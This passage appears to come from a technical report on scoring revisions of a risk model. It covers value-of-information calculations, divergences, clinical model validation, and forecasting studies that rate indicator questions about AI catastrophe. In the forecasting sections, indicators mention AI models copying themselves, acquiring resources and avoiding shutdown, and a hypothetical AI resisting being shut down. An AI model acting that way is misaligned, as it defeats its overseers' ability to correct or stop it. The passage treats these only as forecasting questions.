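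The mixture in the first term gives each outcome the average of its two probabilities. For revision B, the mixture has a catastrophe probability of 0.00175, so the best action is the precaution and H is 1.6. The average of H for the old version (1.1) and H for B (1.6) is 1.35. The divergence is therefore 1.6 − 1.35 = 0.25, which equals the value of finding out which version is right at a weight of 0.5.

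The two are always equal. An action's expected loss under the mixture is the average of its expected losses under the two versions. The first term is therefore the lowest expected loss for someone who must act now and thinks the versions equally likely. The second term is the average, over the two versions, of the lowest expected loss for someone who will learn which version is right before acting. The difference between the terms is the EVPI. Replacing the halves with w and 1 − w gives the EVPI for any other weight.

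Zhao and colleagues prove that this divergence is above zero only when no action is best under both versions, which is why it is zero for A and C. They state the same result for their whole family of divergences, but it fails for a form that subtracts the smaller of H(old) and H(new) instead of their average. For revision A, that form gives 1.25 − 1.10 = 0.15, although the best action hasn't changed. The Jensen-Shannon form is therefore the better choice for a reviewer who wants to know whether a revision affects the decision.

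Zhao and colleagues' formula reduces to the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence when the action is to publish a probability for each outcome and the loss is minus the log of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. The best action is then to publish one's actual probabilities. The divergence is 0.012 for revision A and 0.00050 for revision B, so a forecaster judged this way would gain about 24 times as much from finding out whether A is right as from finding out whether B is. The operator would gain nothing from finding out about A and 0.25 from finding out about B.

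Other standard measures correspond to other decisions. Broniatowski and Stummer describe divergences as the fall in the lowest expected loss when someone can see data before choosing between two distributions. If the reviewer only has to name the right version, with equal weights on the two versions and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, seeing one day's outcome first lowers the expected loss by half the total variation. This reduction is 0.075 for A and 0.00125 for B.

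When a model is meant to estimate a quantity and nobody has specified a decision, *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (2019) uses the variance of the estimate as the expected loss. The value of finding out which version is right is then how much it would reduce that variance. If the two versions have equal weight, this is a quarter of the squared difference between their estimates. A scores 0.0056 if the quantity is the probability of a fault, and B scores 0.0000016 if it is the probability of a catastrophe. Using a measure that seems to avoid choosing a decision can therefore amount to choosing one that the user doesn't face.

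Zhao and colleagues applied their divergence to climate change, comparing the weather in 1981–1999 with that in 2000–2019 at stations around the world. In one version the action was to choose a single crop for a whole period, and in the other it was to choose a mix of solar, wind and conventional energy. The divergence measures how much is lost by sticking to one choice instead of choosing again for the second period. Crops and energy production gave different maps of where the climate had changed most, even though the weather data were the same. Zhao and colleagues present this only as an illustration.

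They also show how to estimate the divergence from samples. If losses are bounded and there are finitely many actions, the error shrinks as the inverse square root of the sample size. But their bound on the error is proportional to the largest possible loss, so it is not much help when a rare catastrophe carries a loss of 1,000.

### Where the weights come from

The weights should change as evidence comes in, but confirming B at the standard used earlier takes about 1,000 days on average, so for a long time the result depends mostly on the starting weight. Someone other than the revision's author should probably choose that weight, since the author presumably believes in the revision.

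It is often easier to ask whether the weight is above or below the point where the best action changes. That point is 0.2 for B and, if a catastrophe costs 10,000, about 0.89 for revision C. The operator should be about 89% sure of C before dropping the precaution, because dropping it wrongly would cost eight times as much as keeping it unnecessarily.

Reviewers who can't agree on a weight can calculate the value over a range of weights. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that EVPI is a concave function of the weights, so its lowest value over a range is at one of the ends, but its highest can be in between. For weights on B from 0.05 to 0.5, the values at the ends are 0.10 and 0.25, and the peak is 0.40. A check that settles which version is right is worthwhile at every weight in the range if it costs less than 0.10 a day, and at none if it costs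 more than 0.40. Between those costs, whether the check is worthwhile depends on the weight.

Calculating the value of information only at the ends of the range can greatly underestimate its maximum. In Iskandar's health example, the highest EVPI under any one of the original probability distributions was £349, but a mixture of them gave £514. For partial and sample information, the lowest value can also be in the middle of the range.

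The operator could instead avoid weights by comparing each action's expected loss under the version that is worse for that action, and choosing the action with the lowest. It would then take the precaution, since its expected loss is 1.6 under both versions with the precaution and up to 3.6 without it. By this rule, finding out which version is right is worth nothing, because the worst-case loss would still be 1.6, even though finding out could save the operator 0.5 a day.

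The rule can also overvalue information. In Iskandar's example with two bets, it values information at 2, although no set of weights gives a value above 1. A worst-case rule may be a reasonable way to choose an action, but it is unreliable for deciding how much to spend on checking a revision.

### Errors that neither version contains

The calculations so far assume that one of the two versions is right. Suppose instead that the reviewer gives a weight of 0.99 to the old version and 0.01 to the possibility that the true probability of a catastrophe is 0.05. The operator should still go without the precaution, but only just. Finding out which is right would be worth 0.01 × (50 − 1), or 0.49 a day, which is more than finding out whether the old version or B is right would be worth at any weight. A value of zero for revision A means only that the difference between A and the old version doesn't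 matter.

*Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models* (Strong, Oakley and Chilcott, 2012) discusses why weighting a set of models can fail. If one of the models is true, its weight will approach 1 as data accumulate, but there is no such guarantee if none is true. Health economists also usually have no data to test a whole model against, because nobody observes the lifetime costs and health of the same population under two competing policies. And it is hard to say how likely an abstract model is to be true.

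One proposal is to estimate how wrong a single model might be. The modeller asks whether each step in the model would give the right result if its inputs were right. If not, the modeller adds a discrepancy term, an uncertain correction with its own probability distribution. Judging how far off one step might be is easier than judging the error in the final answer.

Strong (2012), in *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models*, then treated the discrepancy terms as uncertain inputs and calculated the value of learning them. That value is an upper bound on the expected value of improving the model, because a better model would usually need new, uncertain inputs and so wouldn't remove all the error. Strong and Oakley (2014) published the method in a journal article, *When is a model good enough?*

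Strong's main example is a 1990s model of two treatments for HIV, the drug zidovudine alone or with lamivudine. It has four states, which are two stages of infection, AIDS and death. Patients can only move to a worse state, and the probabilities of doing so are the same every year for 20 years. Strong tested three ways in which this might be wrong, valuing a year of life at £12,000:

| Possible error in the model | Value of learning the discrepancy terms | Value of learning everything uncertain |
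| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk of death rises over time | £7.86 | £401.53 |
| The benefit of the combined treatment fades | £110.21 | £333.43 |
| A patient's earlier health affects later changes | £699.06 | £957.28 |

Learning exactly how the risk of death rises is worth less than £8 per patient, so Strong concluded that the simple model was good enough in that respect. Improving the model to correct either of the other errors might be worthwhile. Allowing for a fading benefit also raised the estimated cost of an extra year of life from £11,749 to £12,409. This is above the £12,000 threshold, so the preferred treatment changed even without new evidence.

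These results depend heavily on how close the decision is. Strong chose £12,000 for a year of life because the two treatments were nearly equally good value at that threshold. At £30,000, the combined treatment was so clearly better that learning any of the inputs or discrepancy terms was worth almost nothing.

The method's main weakness is that the distributions of the discrepancy terms are largely guesses. The first of the three tests alone needed 126 terms, and Strong had to make substantial assumptions about how they were related. But Strong suggests that even crude guesses can be useful if they make the possible errors generously large. If learning the errors would still be worth little, the model is probably good enough for the decision. A reviewer could also add discrepancy terms to the parts of a model that a revision doesn't touch. If learning these errors would be worth much more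 than finding out which version is right, the reviewer's time would be better spent on those parts.

### The cost of the calculation

Comparing two versions takes little computation once the reviewer has the expected loss of every action under each version, which for the operator means four numbers. In larger models, the value of learning every input is also usually easy to calculate, according to *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* (2015), but calculating the value of learning only some of them takes a lot of computation.

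The standard method for estimating what it is worth to know one input exactly uses two nested loops. The outer loop draws a value for that input, and the inner loop runs the model many times with that value fixed while the other inputs vary. With 1,000 draws in each loop, this takes a million runs.

Using too few runs in the inner loop makes information look more valuable than it is, because the analyst picks the best action from noisy averages, and that action often looks best only by chance. Strong developed a shortcut that needs only one set of runs. The analyst sorts the runs by the input of interest, divides them into groups with similar values, finds the best action in each group and averages the results. The analyst can then sort the same runs again for every other input. The shortcut still needs enough runs in each group, which is difficult when the loss comes mostly from rare catastrophes.

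### Validating a clinical prediction model

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a prediction model on new patients before doctors use it, because a small test may lead them to choose the wrong policy. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calculates the expected loss of benefit from this uncertainty.

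Their example is a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors would give more aggressive treatment to dissolve clots to patients with a predicted risk of at least 2%. A doctor who is indifferent at exactly 2% is treating one correctly treated patient as worth 49 unnecessary treatments. The researchers therefore measured each policy by its net benefit:

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × 0.02/0.98

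A true positive is a patient above the threshold who would die, and a false positive is one above it who would survive. In a test on 500 patients, the model's net benefit was 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone. The gain of 0.0020 is equivalent to two more true positives per 1,000 patients, with no more false positives.

To see how uncertain this result was, the researchers drew 10,000 random resamples of the 500 patients. Using the model was best in 75.9% of them, and treating everyone was best in the rest. For each resample, they recorded how much better the best policy was than using the model, which was zero when using the model was best. The average of these differences, 0.0005, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI).

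That is a small gain per patient, but across the more than 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, settling the question would be worth 400 more true positives or 19,600 fewer unnecessary treatments. The researchers concluded that collecting more data seemed justified, since validation studies often reuse existing records and are fairly cheap.

The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.0050 to 0.0055, so a conventional significance test wouldn't have shown that the model was better than treating everyone. But doctors still have to decide what to do in the meantime, and using the model has the higher expected benefit. The EVPI is a better guide to whether a larger test is worthwhile, because it accounts for how much benefit a wrong choice would lose.

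The method also works with competing models, so a reviewer could use it to compare an old version with a new one. It is risky for rare events because resampling can't produce an event that isn't in the data. If the operator has records of 200 days without a catastrophe, every resample will also have none. Going without the precaution will then look better in every resample, and the estimated EVPI will be zero. But even if revision B is right, there is a 55% chance of such a record. An operator who started with a weight of 0.1 on B should still give it about 0.06 after those 200 days, and finding out whether B is right would be worth 0.13 a day.

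## How forecasting researchers score informative questions

Forecasters often can't specify the actions and losses that these calculations need. They may want to know which nearer events would be most informative about an event decades away, even when there is no agreement on how to respond to it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make and use predictions, has developed a score for how informative the nearer events are.

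### Calculating the score

The method uses an ultimate event, which the forecaster cares about, and an indicator, an earlier event that may help predict it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked forecasters for the probability of the ultimate event, the probability of the indicator, and the probability of the ultimate event if the indicator happens. These determine the probability of the ultimate event if the indicator doesn't happen, because the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities that the indicator does and doesn't happen, must average to the forecaster's overall probability of the ultimate event.

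Suppose a forecaster gives the ultimate event a 1% probability, the indicator 10%, and the ultimate event 5% if the indicator happens. If the indicator doesn't happen, the ultimate event's probability is (0.01 − 0.1 × 0.05) / 0.9, or about 0.56%.

The log-score value of information is the KL divergence of the updated forecast relative to the current one, averaged over the two answers:

- If the indicator happens, the divergence is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99), or 0.0413.
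- If it doesn't, the divergence is 0.0056 × ln(0.0056/0.01) + 0.9944 × ln(0.9944/0.99), or 0.0012.
- The average is 0.1 × 0.0413 + 0.9 × 0.0012, or about 0.0052 nats.

This is how much the forecaster expects to gain in log score on the ultimate event by learning whether the indicator happens.

The most informative answer possible would reveal whether the ultimate event will happen. That would be worth −0.01 × ln 0.01 − 0.99 × ln 0.99, or 0.056 nats, the event's entropy. The indicator is worth about 9% of this maximum.

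McCaslin and colleagues mainly report this percentage because the maximum depends on the starting estimate. The maximum is 0.0079 nats for someone who gives the event a 0.1% chance and 0.56 nats for someone who gives it a 25% chance, so raw scores would make almost any question look more informative to the second person. The percentage is also the same in nats, bits or base-10 logarithms, and published scores use more than one of these.

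### The same score at different thresholds

The score doesn't depend on what anyone could do about the event. Suppose the event costs 1,000 and a precaution would prevent it completely. The table shows what the answer is worth at four prices for the precaution, which correspond to four decision thresholds:

| Threshold | Choice now | If the indicator happens | If it doesn't | Value of the answer | Share of maximum score |
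| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | Precaution | Precaution | Precaution | 0 | 9% |
| 0.8% | Precaution | Precaution | No precaution | 2.2 | 9% |
| 2% | No precaution | Precaution | No precaution | 3.0 | 9% |
| 10% | No precaution | No precaution | No precaution | 0 | 9% |

At a threshold of 2%, the answer is worth 0.1 × (50 − 20), or 3, because it has a 10% chance of leading the user to take a worthwhile precaution. At a threshold of 10%, it is worth nothing, because even bad news raises the probability only to 5%. The answer can change the choice only if the threshold is between 0.56% and 5%.

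The two measures are exactly linked. Suppose the event costs 1 and the precaution costs t, so that t is the threshold. The log-score value, 0.0052, is the value of the answer at each threshold, weighted by 1 / (t × (1 − t)) and integrated over thresholds from 0 to 1. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 1,000 at 0.001, so decisions about rare events count heavily. The score is therefore a reasonable choice when many people with different thresholds will use a forecast, but for an operator with one known threshold, it mostly averages over other people's decisions.

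### Scoring the three revisions

A reviewer can score a revision by treating "the new version is right" as the indicator. With equal weights on the old and new versions, the operator's three revisions score as follows:

| Revision | Ultimate event | Score in nats | Maximum in nats | Share of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Fault | 0.012 | 0.66 | 1.8% |
| A | Catastrophe | 0 | 0.0043 | 0% |
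| B | Catastrophe | 0.00050 | 0.013 | 3.9% |
| C | Catastrophe | 0.00011 | 0.0025 | 4.2% |

The raw scores match the Jensen-Shannon divergences computed earlier, so across all events they rank the harmless revision A first. On the catastrophe question alone they rank B first, which is correct for this operator. The percentages rank C above B, because C makes a catastrophe so unlikely that less uncertainty is left to remove. The percentage is useful for comparing forecasters who start from different estimates, but it is a poor way to rank revisions that themselves change the estimate.

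### The 2024 study of AI risk questions

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether structured interviews produce more informative questions than forecasting platforms do. Their ultimate event was human extinction caused by AI before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of accuracy. The interviewers asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change the person's estimate. A team of writers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria.

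Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used those answers to help choose a shortlist, and the same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. In all, seven or eight people rated 13 of the interview questions and 10 popular questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The highest score, 6.34% of the maximum, went to a question about whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and experts would judge the response ineffective. The best platform question, about whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence,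 scored 0.28%.

This is weak evidence for the method. People who use forecasting platforms rarely choose questions for how informative they are about extinction. Most of the interview questions had also passed an earlier selection by the same people who later rated them. Single respondents also had a large influence on the results. The second-highest score, 3.55%, went to a question about AI systems cutting many people off from their money, votes or freedom of movement by 2030. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which gives a score of 25% of the maximum. Without that one rating, the question's average would be about 0.5% and the ninefold advantage would be roughly sixfold.

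Scores also depend on who is forecasting. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average. A separate group of 11 experts, four to six of whom rated each question, put it at 16.8%. The experts' highest-scoring question was whether the world would still have no aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070. It scored 14.71% of the maximum with the experts and 0.37% with the superforecasters. A reviewer who uses someone else's list of indicators is therefore also relying on that person's beliefs about the risk.

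### Measuring whether an answer would narrow a disagreement

Reviewers who disagree about a model might look for the question whose answer would bring their views closest together. The institute tried this in an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe eight weeks of discussion in April and May 2023 among 22 people, half sceptical about AI risk and half concerned. The ultimate event was an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. During the project, the concerned group's median estimate of its probability fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

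The researchers measured each indicator's value of discrimination, which is the current disagreement between two people minus their expected disagreement after learning the indicator's answer. They define disagreement by how much log score each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. Dividing the value of discrimination by the current disagreement gives a percentage, which is negative if the answer is expected to increase their disagreement.

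The best indicator for narrowing disagreement was whether an evaluation group such as METR would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Here are the forecasts of the pair with the median result:

| | Chance of this finding | Estimate now | Estimate if found | Estimate if not found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical participant | 15.0% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
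| Concerned participant | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The two people disagree about how likely the finding is, so the method uses a compromise probability of 22.2%, based on the geometric mean of their odds. Learning the answer would then remove 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as narrowing the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, but the 5.35% is measured in log scores, not points. Averaging the gaps in the table gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.6%.

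Nearly all of this narrowing comes from using a compromise probability. Someone with consistent forecasts can't expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. If the concerned participant's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. If the sceptic's 15% is right, it falls to 20.9, because the evaluators will probably find nothing and the concerned participant will become less worried. So the indicator brings the two closer because they expect different things to happen by 2030, rather than by persuading the sceptic.

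The main result was that no question resolving by 2030 accounted for much of the disagreement. The METR question, counting a version that participants answered more quickly, was the best for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Some questions would increase the disagreement. If prominent alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group would become much less worried and the sceptics would hardly react, so this question had a value of about −10%. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030.

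The institute's scores can also be low for unlikely warning signs that would matter a great deal if they appeared. One question asked whether AI would cause two separate disasters by 2030, with the second killing more people than the first. The median sceptic said this would raise the estimated risk from 0.1% to 1.3%. But sceptics thought it very unlikely, and the median score was 0.01% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore list such events separately as "red flags". Anyone monitoring a world model should do the same, since watching for an unlikely event may take very little effort.

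### What has happened since 2024

In their August 2024 interview study, McCaslin and colleagues wrote that public forecasting platforms had not yet scored their questions in this way or rewarded people for writing informative ones. The researchers had discussed the idea with platforms including Metaculus and posted several of their best questions on two platforms to see if people would forecast on them.

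Much of the Forecasting Research Institute's work in 2025 was on other problems. It published posts on biosecurity risks from language models, the accuracy of near-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament on existential risk, and a new long-term panel of AI experts. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), a journal article on the adversarial collaboration, also appeared.

In September 2026, institute researchers and colleagues at the University of Chicago returned to choosing questions, this time with language models writing them. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked eight models to propose an indicator for each one that would resolve within a given 30-day window. It then computed the KL divergence between the market's average prices in the 24 hours before and after the indicator resolved, instead of asking forecasters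 how they would update.

This can't give the score of a single indicator, because only one of its two possible outcomes happens. The indicator in the worked example is worth 0.0052 nats, but an observer would record 0.0413 if it happened and 0.0012 if it didn't. Over many indicators, the recorded values average out to the right figure if prices are unbiased and the indicators caused the price changes. Prices seem to be approximately unbiased, since across 2,088 cases the average price after an indicator resolved was close to the average price before.

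The second condition is harder to meet because prices also respond to other news. A moment picked at random scored 0.007 bits on average, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. The researchers could not fairly test the newest models because they might have seen the outcomes in training, so the results provide little evidence about the models available now.

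An indicator's wording could greatly affect its score. One market question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model's indicator was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and the market moved by 0.135 bits. Traders had already adjusted by the time the charges came four days later, and the second indicator scored 0.002.

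### Conditional forecasts and the effects of actions

An indicator can predict an event without causing it. A falling barometer is informative about storms, though breaking it won't prevent them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore didn't ask whether the links in their interviewees' forecasts were causal.

This becomes a problem when the condition is something the user could do. Suppose the operator can take a precaution that halves the risk of catastrophe, but does so only on stormy days, when the risk would otherwise be 0.02. On other days the risk is 0.0001. An accurate forecaster will give a catastrophe a probability of 0.01 if the operator takes the precaution and 0.0001 if not. Someone who read those numbers as the effects of the two actions would conclude that the precaution makes a catastrophe 100 times as likely.

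The forecasts correctly describe what to expect once we learn that the operator took the precaution, but learning this also tells us that a storm is coming. To choose an action, the operator needs to predict what would happen on the same day with and without the precaution. These two kinds of prediction are the same only if the operator's choice reveals nothing else about the risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their own survey. They asked for the probability of a catastrophe conditional on some event, and most participants seem to have considered everything the event would imply about the world. For example, a forecaster might say that the risk would be higher if the United States passed a set of AI regulations, because Congress might pass them only after something alarming had happened. That answer would not be evidence against the regulations.

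Conditional prediction markets have this problem too. In these markets, people trade on whether an event will happen if a condition is met, and the platform cancels the trades if it isn't. Traders in a market on "catastrophe if the operator takes the precaution" win or lose money only on days when the operator takes it, so their prices will reflect the storms on those days. A larger market or better-informed traders won't remove this effect, unless the traders already know everything that influences the operator's choice.

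One solution is to make some of the choices at random. If the operator tossed a coin on a few stormy days, and the market counted only those days, the prices should be near 0.01 with the precaution and 0.02 without it. This is impractical for most decisions about catastrophes. Another solution is to ask forecasters for the effect itself. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) does this with 14,103 questions built from the advance plans of studies behind 39 papers. Each question specifies an intervention or a contrast between treatments, the outcome and the relevant population, so a forecaster has to estimate a difference rather than what the intervention would indicate about the world. Someone filling in a world model's probabilities for each action should ask for them this way.

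### Do people update as they say they will?

The scores depend on forecasters' predictions of what they would later believe. Nobody has yet been able to check these predictions properly for the AI risk studies, because most of the near-term questions don't resolve until 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same people again then and comparing their new estimates with the predicted ones.

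The evidence so far is not encouraging. Many forecasters had to be prompted to correct answers implying that the indicator and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all. Estimates also changed for reasons that no indicator captured. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. On average, the group had said that only two of the 15 indicators in the main ratings would raise their estimates by that much. The changes may have come from events in between or from thinking through the scenarios more carefully.

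A real event also comes with details that the question leaves out. If forecasters are asked to imagine that an AI resists being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture an AI defying a government, while a sceptic may picture something that only technically counts. Both may react differently to the real event than to the one they imagined. Even the direction of their reaction is uncertain, because some concerned participants said they would be less worried if METR found dangerous abilities, since that would mean evaluators were catching problems in time.

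Forecasters can also get the indicators' probabilities wrong. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. A forecaster who greatly underestimates the probability of an informative event will usually score it too low.

Dai and colleagues found more encouraging evidence, though with language models instead of people. They gave three models the answer to an indicator and asked for a new forecast of the ultimate question. With answers to the indicators proposed by Claude Opus 4.6, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. This shows that answers to well-chosen indicators can make forecasts more accurate, but not that forecasters can predict how much those answers will change their forecasts.

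A computer model is easier to test than a person. If a world model includes the indicator, the reviewer can set it to "yes" and then to "no" and read off the probability each time, instead of guessing how the model would respond. But these results apply only to the current version. If the indicator happens and the modellers rewrite the model in response, the probability could change by far more than the old version implied.

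## Changes to the estimated risk of a catastrophe

A reviewer who doesn't know which decisions a model will inform can add up the regret over many possible decisions. For a yes-or-no event, this sum can equal one of several standard divergences, depending on how much weight each decision gets. The usual weights suit common events much better than catastrophes.

### Divergences as sums of regret

Suppose an event costs 1 and a precaution that prevents it costs t, so that t is also the decision threshold. A revision raises the event's probability from q to p. If t is below q, the user takes the precaution under both versions, and if t is above p, the user does without it under both. Only a threshold between q and p produces any regret. There, the old version recommends going without the precaution, which has an expected loss of p under the new version, while taking it costs only t. The regret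 is p − t. (If the revision lowers the probability, the regret is t − p.)

With a weight w(t) for each threshold, the total is

total regret = ∫ (p − t) × w(t) dt, from t = q to t = p

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) works out the total regret for several ways of weighting the thresholds. If every threshold has a weight of 1, the regret falls in a straight line from p − q at the old probability to zero at the new one. The total is the area of the triangle under that line, (p − q)²/2.

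If the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), the expression inside the integral equals p/t − (1 − p)/(1 − t), and the total is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the KL divergence of the new version relative to the old one for this event.

Choosing a divergence therefore means choosing how much weight each decision gets. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, describe the weights as a portfolio of yes-or-no decisions that someone may face later. Equal weights suit a person who thinks all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely. With equal weights, the thresholds that revision B crosses, from 0.0005 to 0.003, make up 0.25% of the portfolio. KL divergence gives those thresholds weights of about 330 to 2,000, compared with 4 to 5 for the thresholds that revision A crosses on the fault question.

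A similar result holds for models with many outcomes. *Distances Based on the Perimeter of the Risk Set* (Österreicher, 2013) shows that each divergence in a large family, including KL divergence and total variation, is a weighted sum over decisions about which of two distributions produced an observation. The weights are assigned to the distributions' prior probabilities, and the user can adjust them to the application.

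KL divergence gives more weight to changes near zero than the squared measure does, but still too little for the operator. As with the Brier and log scores earlier, A's change to the fault counts 3,600 times as much as B's change to the catastrophe under the squared measure and about 17 times as much under KL divergence. Part of the reason is that both calculations assign every event a loss of 1, so a fault counts as much as a catastrophe. Multiplying each total by the event's actual loss, 2 for a fault and 1,000 for a catastrophe, makes B's change count 29 times as much as A's under KL divergence. Under the squared measure, A's change still counts about 7 times as much as B's.

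### A score weighted to safety decisions

These totals still include decisions nobody will face. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, derive versions of the Brier score and log score that average regret over a limited range of thresholds. They suggest excluding thresholds so low that the precaution would do more harm than any realistic good, or so high that nobody would demand that much certainty before acting.

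For the operator, this means asking how many unnecessary precautions it is worth taking to avert one catastrophe. If reasonable answers run from 100 to 10,000, the thresholds run from 0.01 down to 0.0001. The same approach gives a score for revisions:

safety-weighted score = loss from the event × average regret over thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.01

The average here gives each factor of ten in the threshold the same weight. Each revision's score, for the event whose probability it changes, compares with the earlier totals as follows:

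| Measure | A (fault) | B (catastrophe) | C (catastrophe) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the squared difference | 0.0113 | 0.0000031 | 0.0000001 |
| KL divergence | 0.0498 | 0.00288 | 0.000335 |
| KL divergence × loss | 0.0996 | 2.88 | 0.335 |
| Safety-weighted score | 0 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

The last row can be read as a case where a catastrophe costs 1,000 and a precaution against it costs between 0.1 and 10. In that case, keeping the old choice after revision B adds 0.62 to the expected loss on average. Revision A scores zero because the range includes no thresholds between 0.30 and 0.45.

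The score depends on which cost the reviewer holds fixed. Suppose the precaution always costs 1 and a catastrophe costs an uncertain amount between 100 and 10,000. The thresholds are the same as before, but the average regret is 0.70 for B and 0.26 for C. C's score is nearly four times its earlier value because C matters only when a catastrophe costs more than 2,000, and these larger losses now count in full. Flores and colleagues note a related limitation of their scores, which assume that the cost of missing an event stays the same as the threshold varies.

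Scoring real models over a limited range of thresholds can reverse a comparison between them. Guidelines disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before doctors offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, with proposed thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict this risk, including one adjusted to perform well at a threshold of 2%. They measured log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The adjusted model had the worst ordinary log loss, at 0.193 compared with 0.155 or 0.156 for the others, but the best loss over the disputed range, at 0.0123 compared with 0.0153.

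Few researchers evaluate models this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right. Using accuracy is equivalent to choosing a single threshold of 0.5.

### Worst-case regret

A cautious reviewer might measure a change by its largest regret over a set of decisions instead of its average regret. For an event that causes a loss of 1, the regret is largest when the threshold is right next to the old probability, where it almost equals the difference between the old and new probabilities. The largest regret over all thresholds is therefore 0.15 for A's change to the fault and 0.0025 for B's change to the catastrophe. With the operator's actual losses and the safety range of thresholds,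 the largest regret is 0 for A, 2.5 for B and 0.45 for C.

*U-Calibration* (2023) applies this idea to forecasters who don't know who will use their forecasts. It measures forecasts by the largest regret of any user whose losses stay within fixed limits. Checking only users who face a single threshold, instead of every possible user, gives the correct result to within a constant factor. However, the fixed limits are a problem for catastrophes, because A's change looks worse again if the same limits apply to users worried about faults and users worried about catastrophes.

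Worst-case regret can also guide the choice of action when the reviewer doesn't know which version is right. Skipping the precaution gives the operator a regret of 2 if revision B is right, while taking it gives a regret of 0.5 if the old version is right. Taking the precaution therefore has the smaller worst-case regret, and the reviewer can reach this conclusion without assigning a weight to either version.

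Che and colleagues prefer minimising the worst-case regret to guarding against the worst possible payoff, because the latter can lead people to ignore evidence. Suppose someone who thinks a claim is 50% likely hears one report supporting it, from a source whose accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Guarding against the worst payoff means assuming that the source is worthless and staying at 50%. Minimising the worst-case regret, measured by squared error, gives 75%, which is 25 points from the correct probability whether the source is perfect (100%) or worthless (50%). A reviewer who receives a revision based on data of unknown quality is in much the same position. However, if the source is informative, someone who minimises worst-case regret will eventually learn the truth, but much more slowly than someone who knows how accurate the source is.

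### Worst cases among nearby models

Another approach is to find the highest expected loss among all models whose KL divergence from the old version is at most some limit, including models that nobody has proposed. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) reviews methods for doing this. The worst such model comes from multiplying the old version's probability of each outcome by e^(λ × loss) and rescaling the results to add up to one. A larger limit means a larger λ, which moves more probability towards the worst outcomes.

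If the operator goes without the precaution, the worst model within a KL divergence radius of 0.0029 of the old version is revision B, in which the probability of the catastrophe is 0.003, of the fault 0.30 and of neither 0.697. A dangerous change can therefore require very little KL divergence. A radius of 0.05, just large enough to include the harmless revision A, also includes models in which the probability of catastrophe is nearly 0.019, about 37 times the old figure.

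An obvious objection is that the radius is arbitrary. The minimum divergence needed to reach the operator's threshold is 0.00019, so a slightly smaller radius excludes every model that would justify the precaution, while a slightly larger one includes at least one. Watson and Holmes call the choice of radius an open problem. In a response, *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, Robert and Rousseau (2016) argue that sets defined by KL divergence are too abstract for anyone to choose their size by intuition. They add that a fixed radius can give a false impression of robustness when a model has been fitted to a lot of data, because all the models within the radius will be very similar even if the reference model is badly wrong. They suggest setting limits on some quantity of interest instead. The operator could, for instance, consider every model with a catastrophe probability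 between 0.0001 and 0.002.

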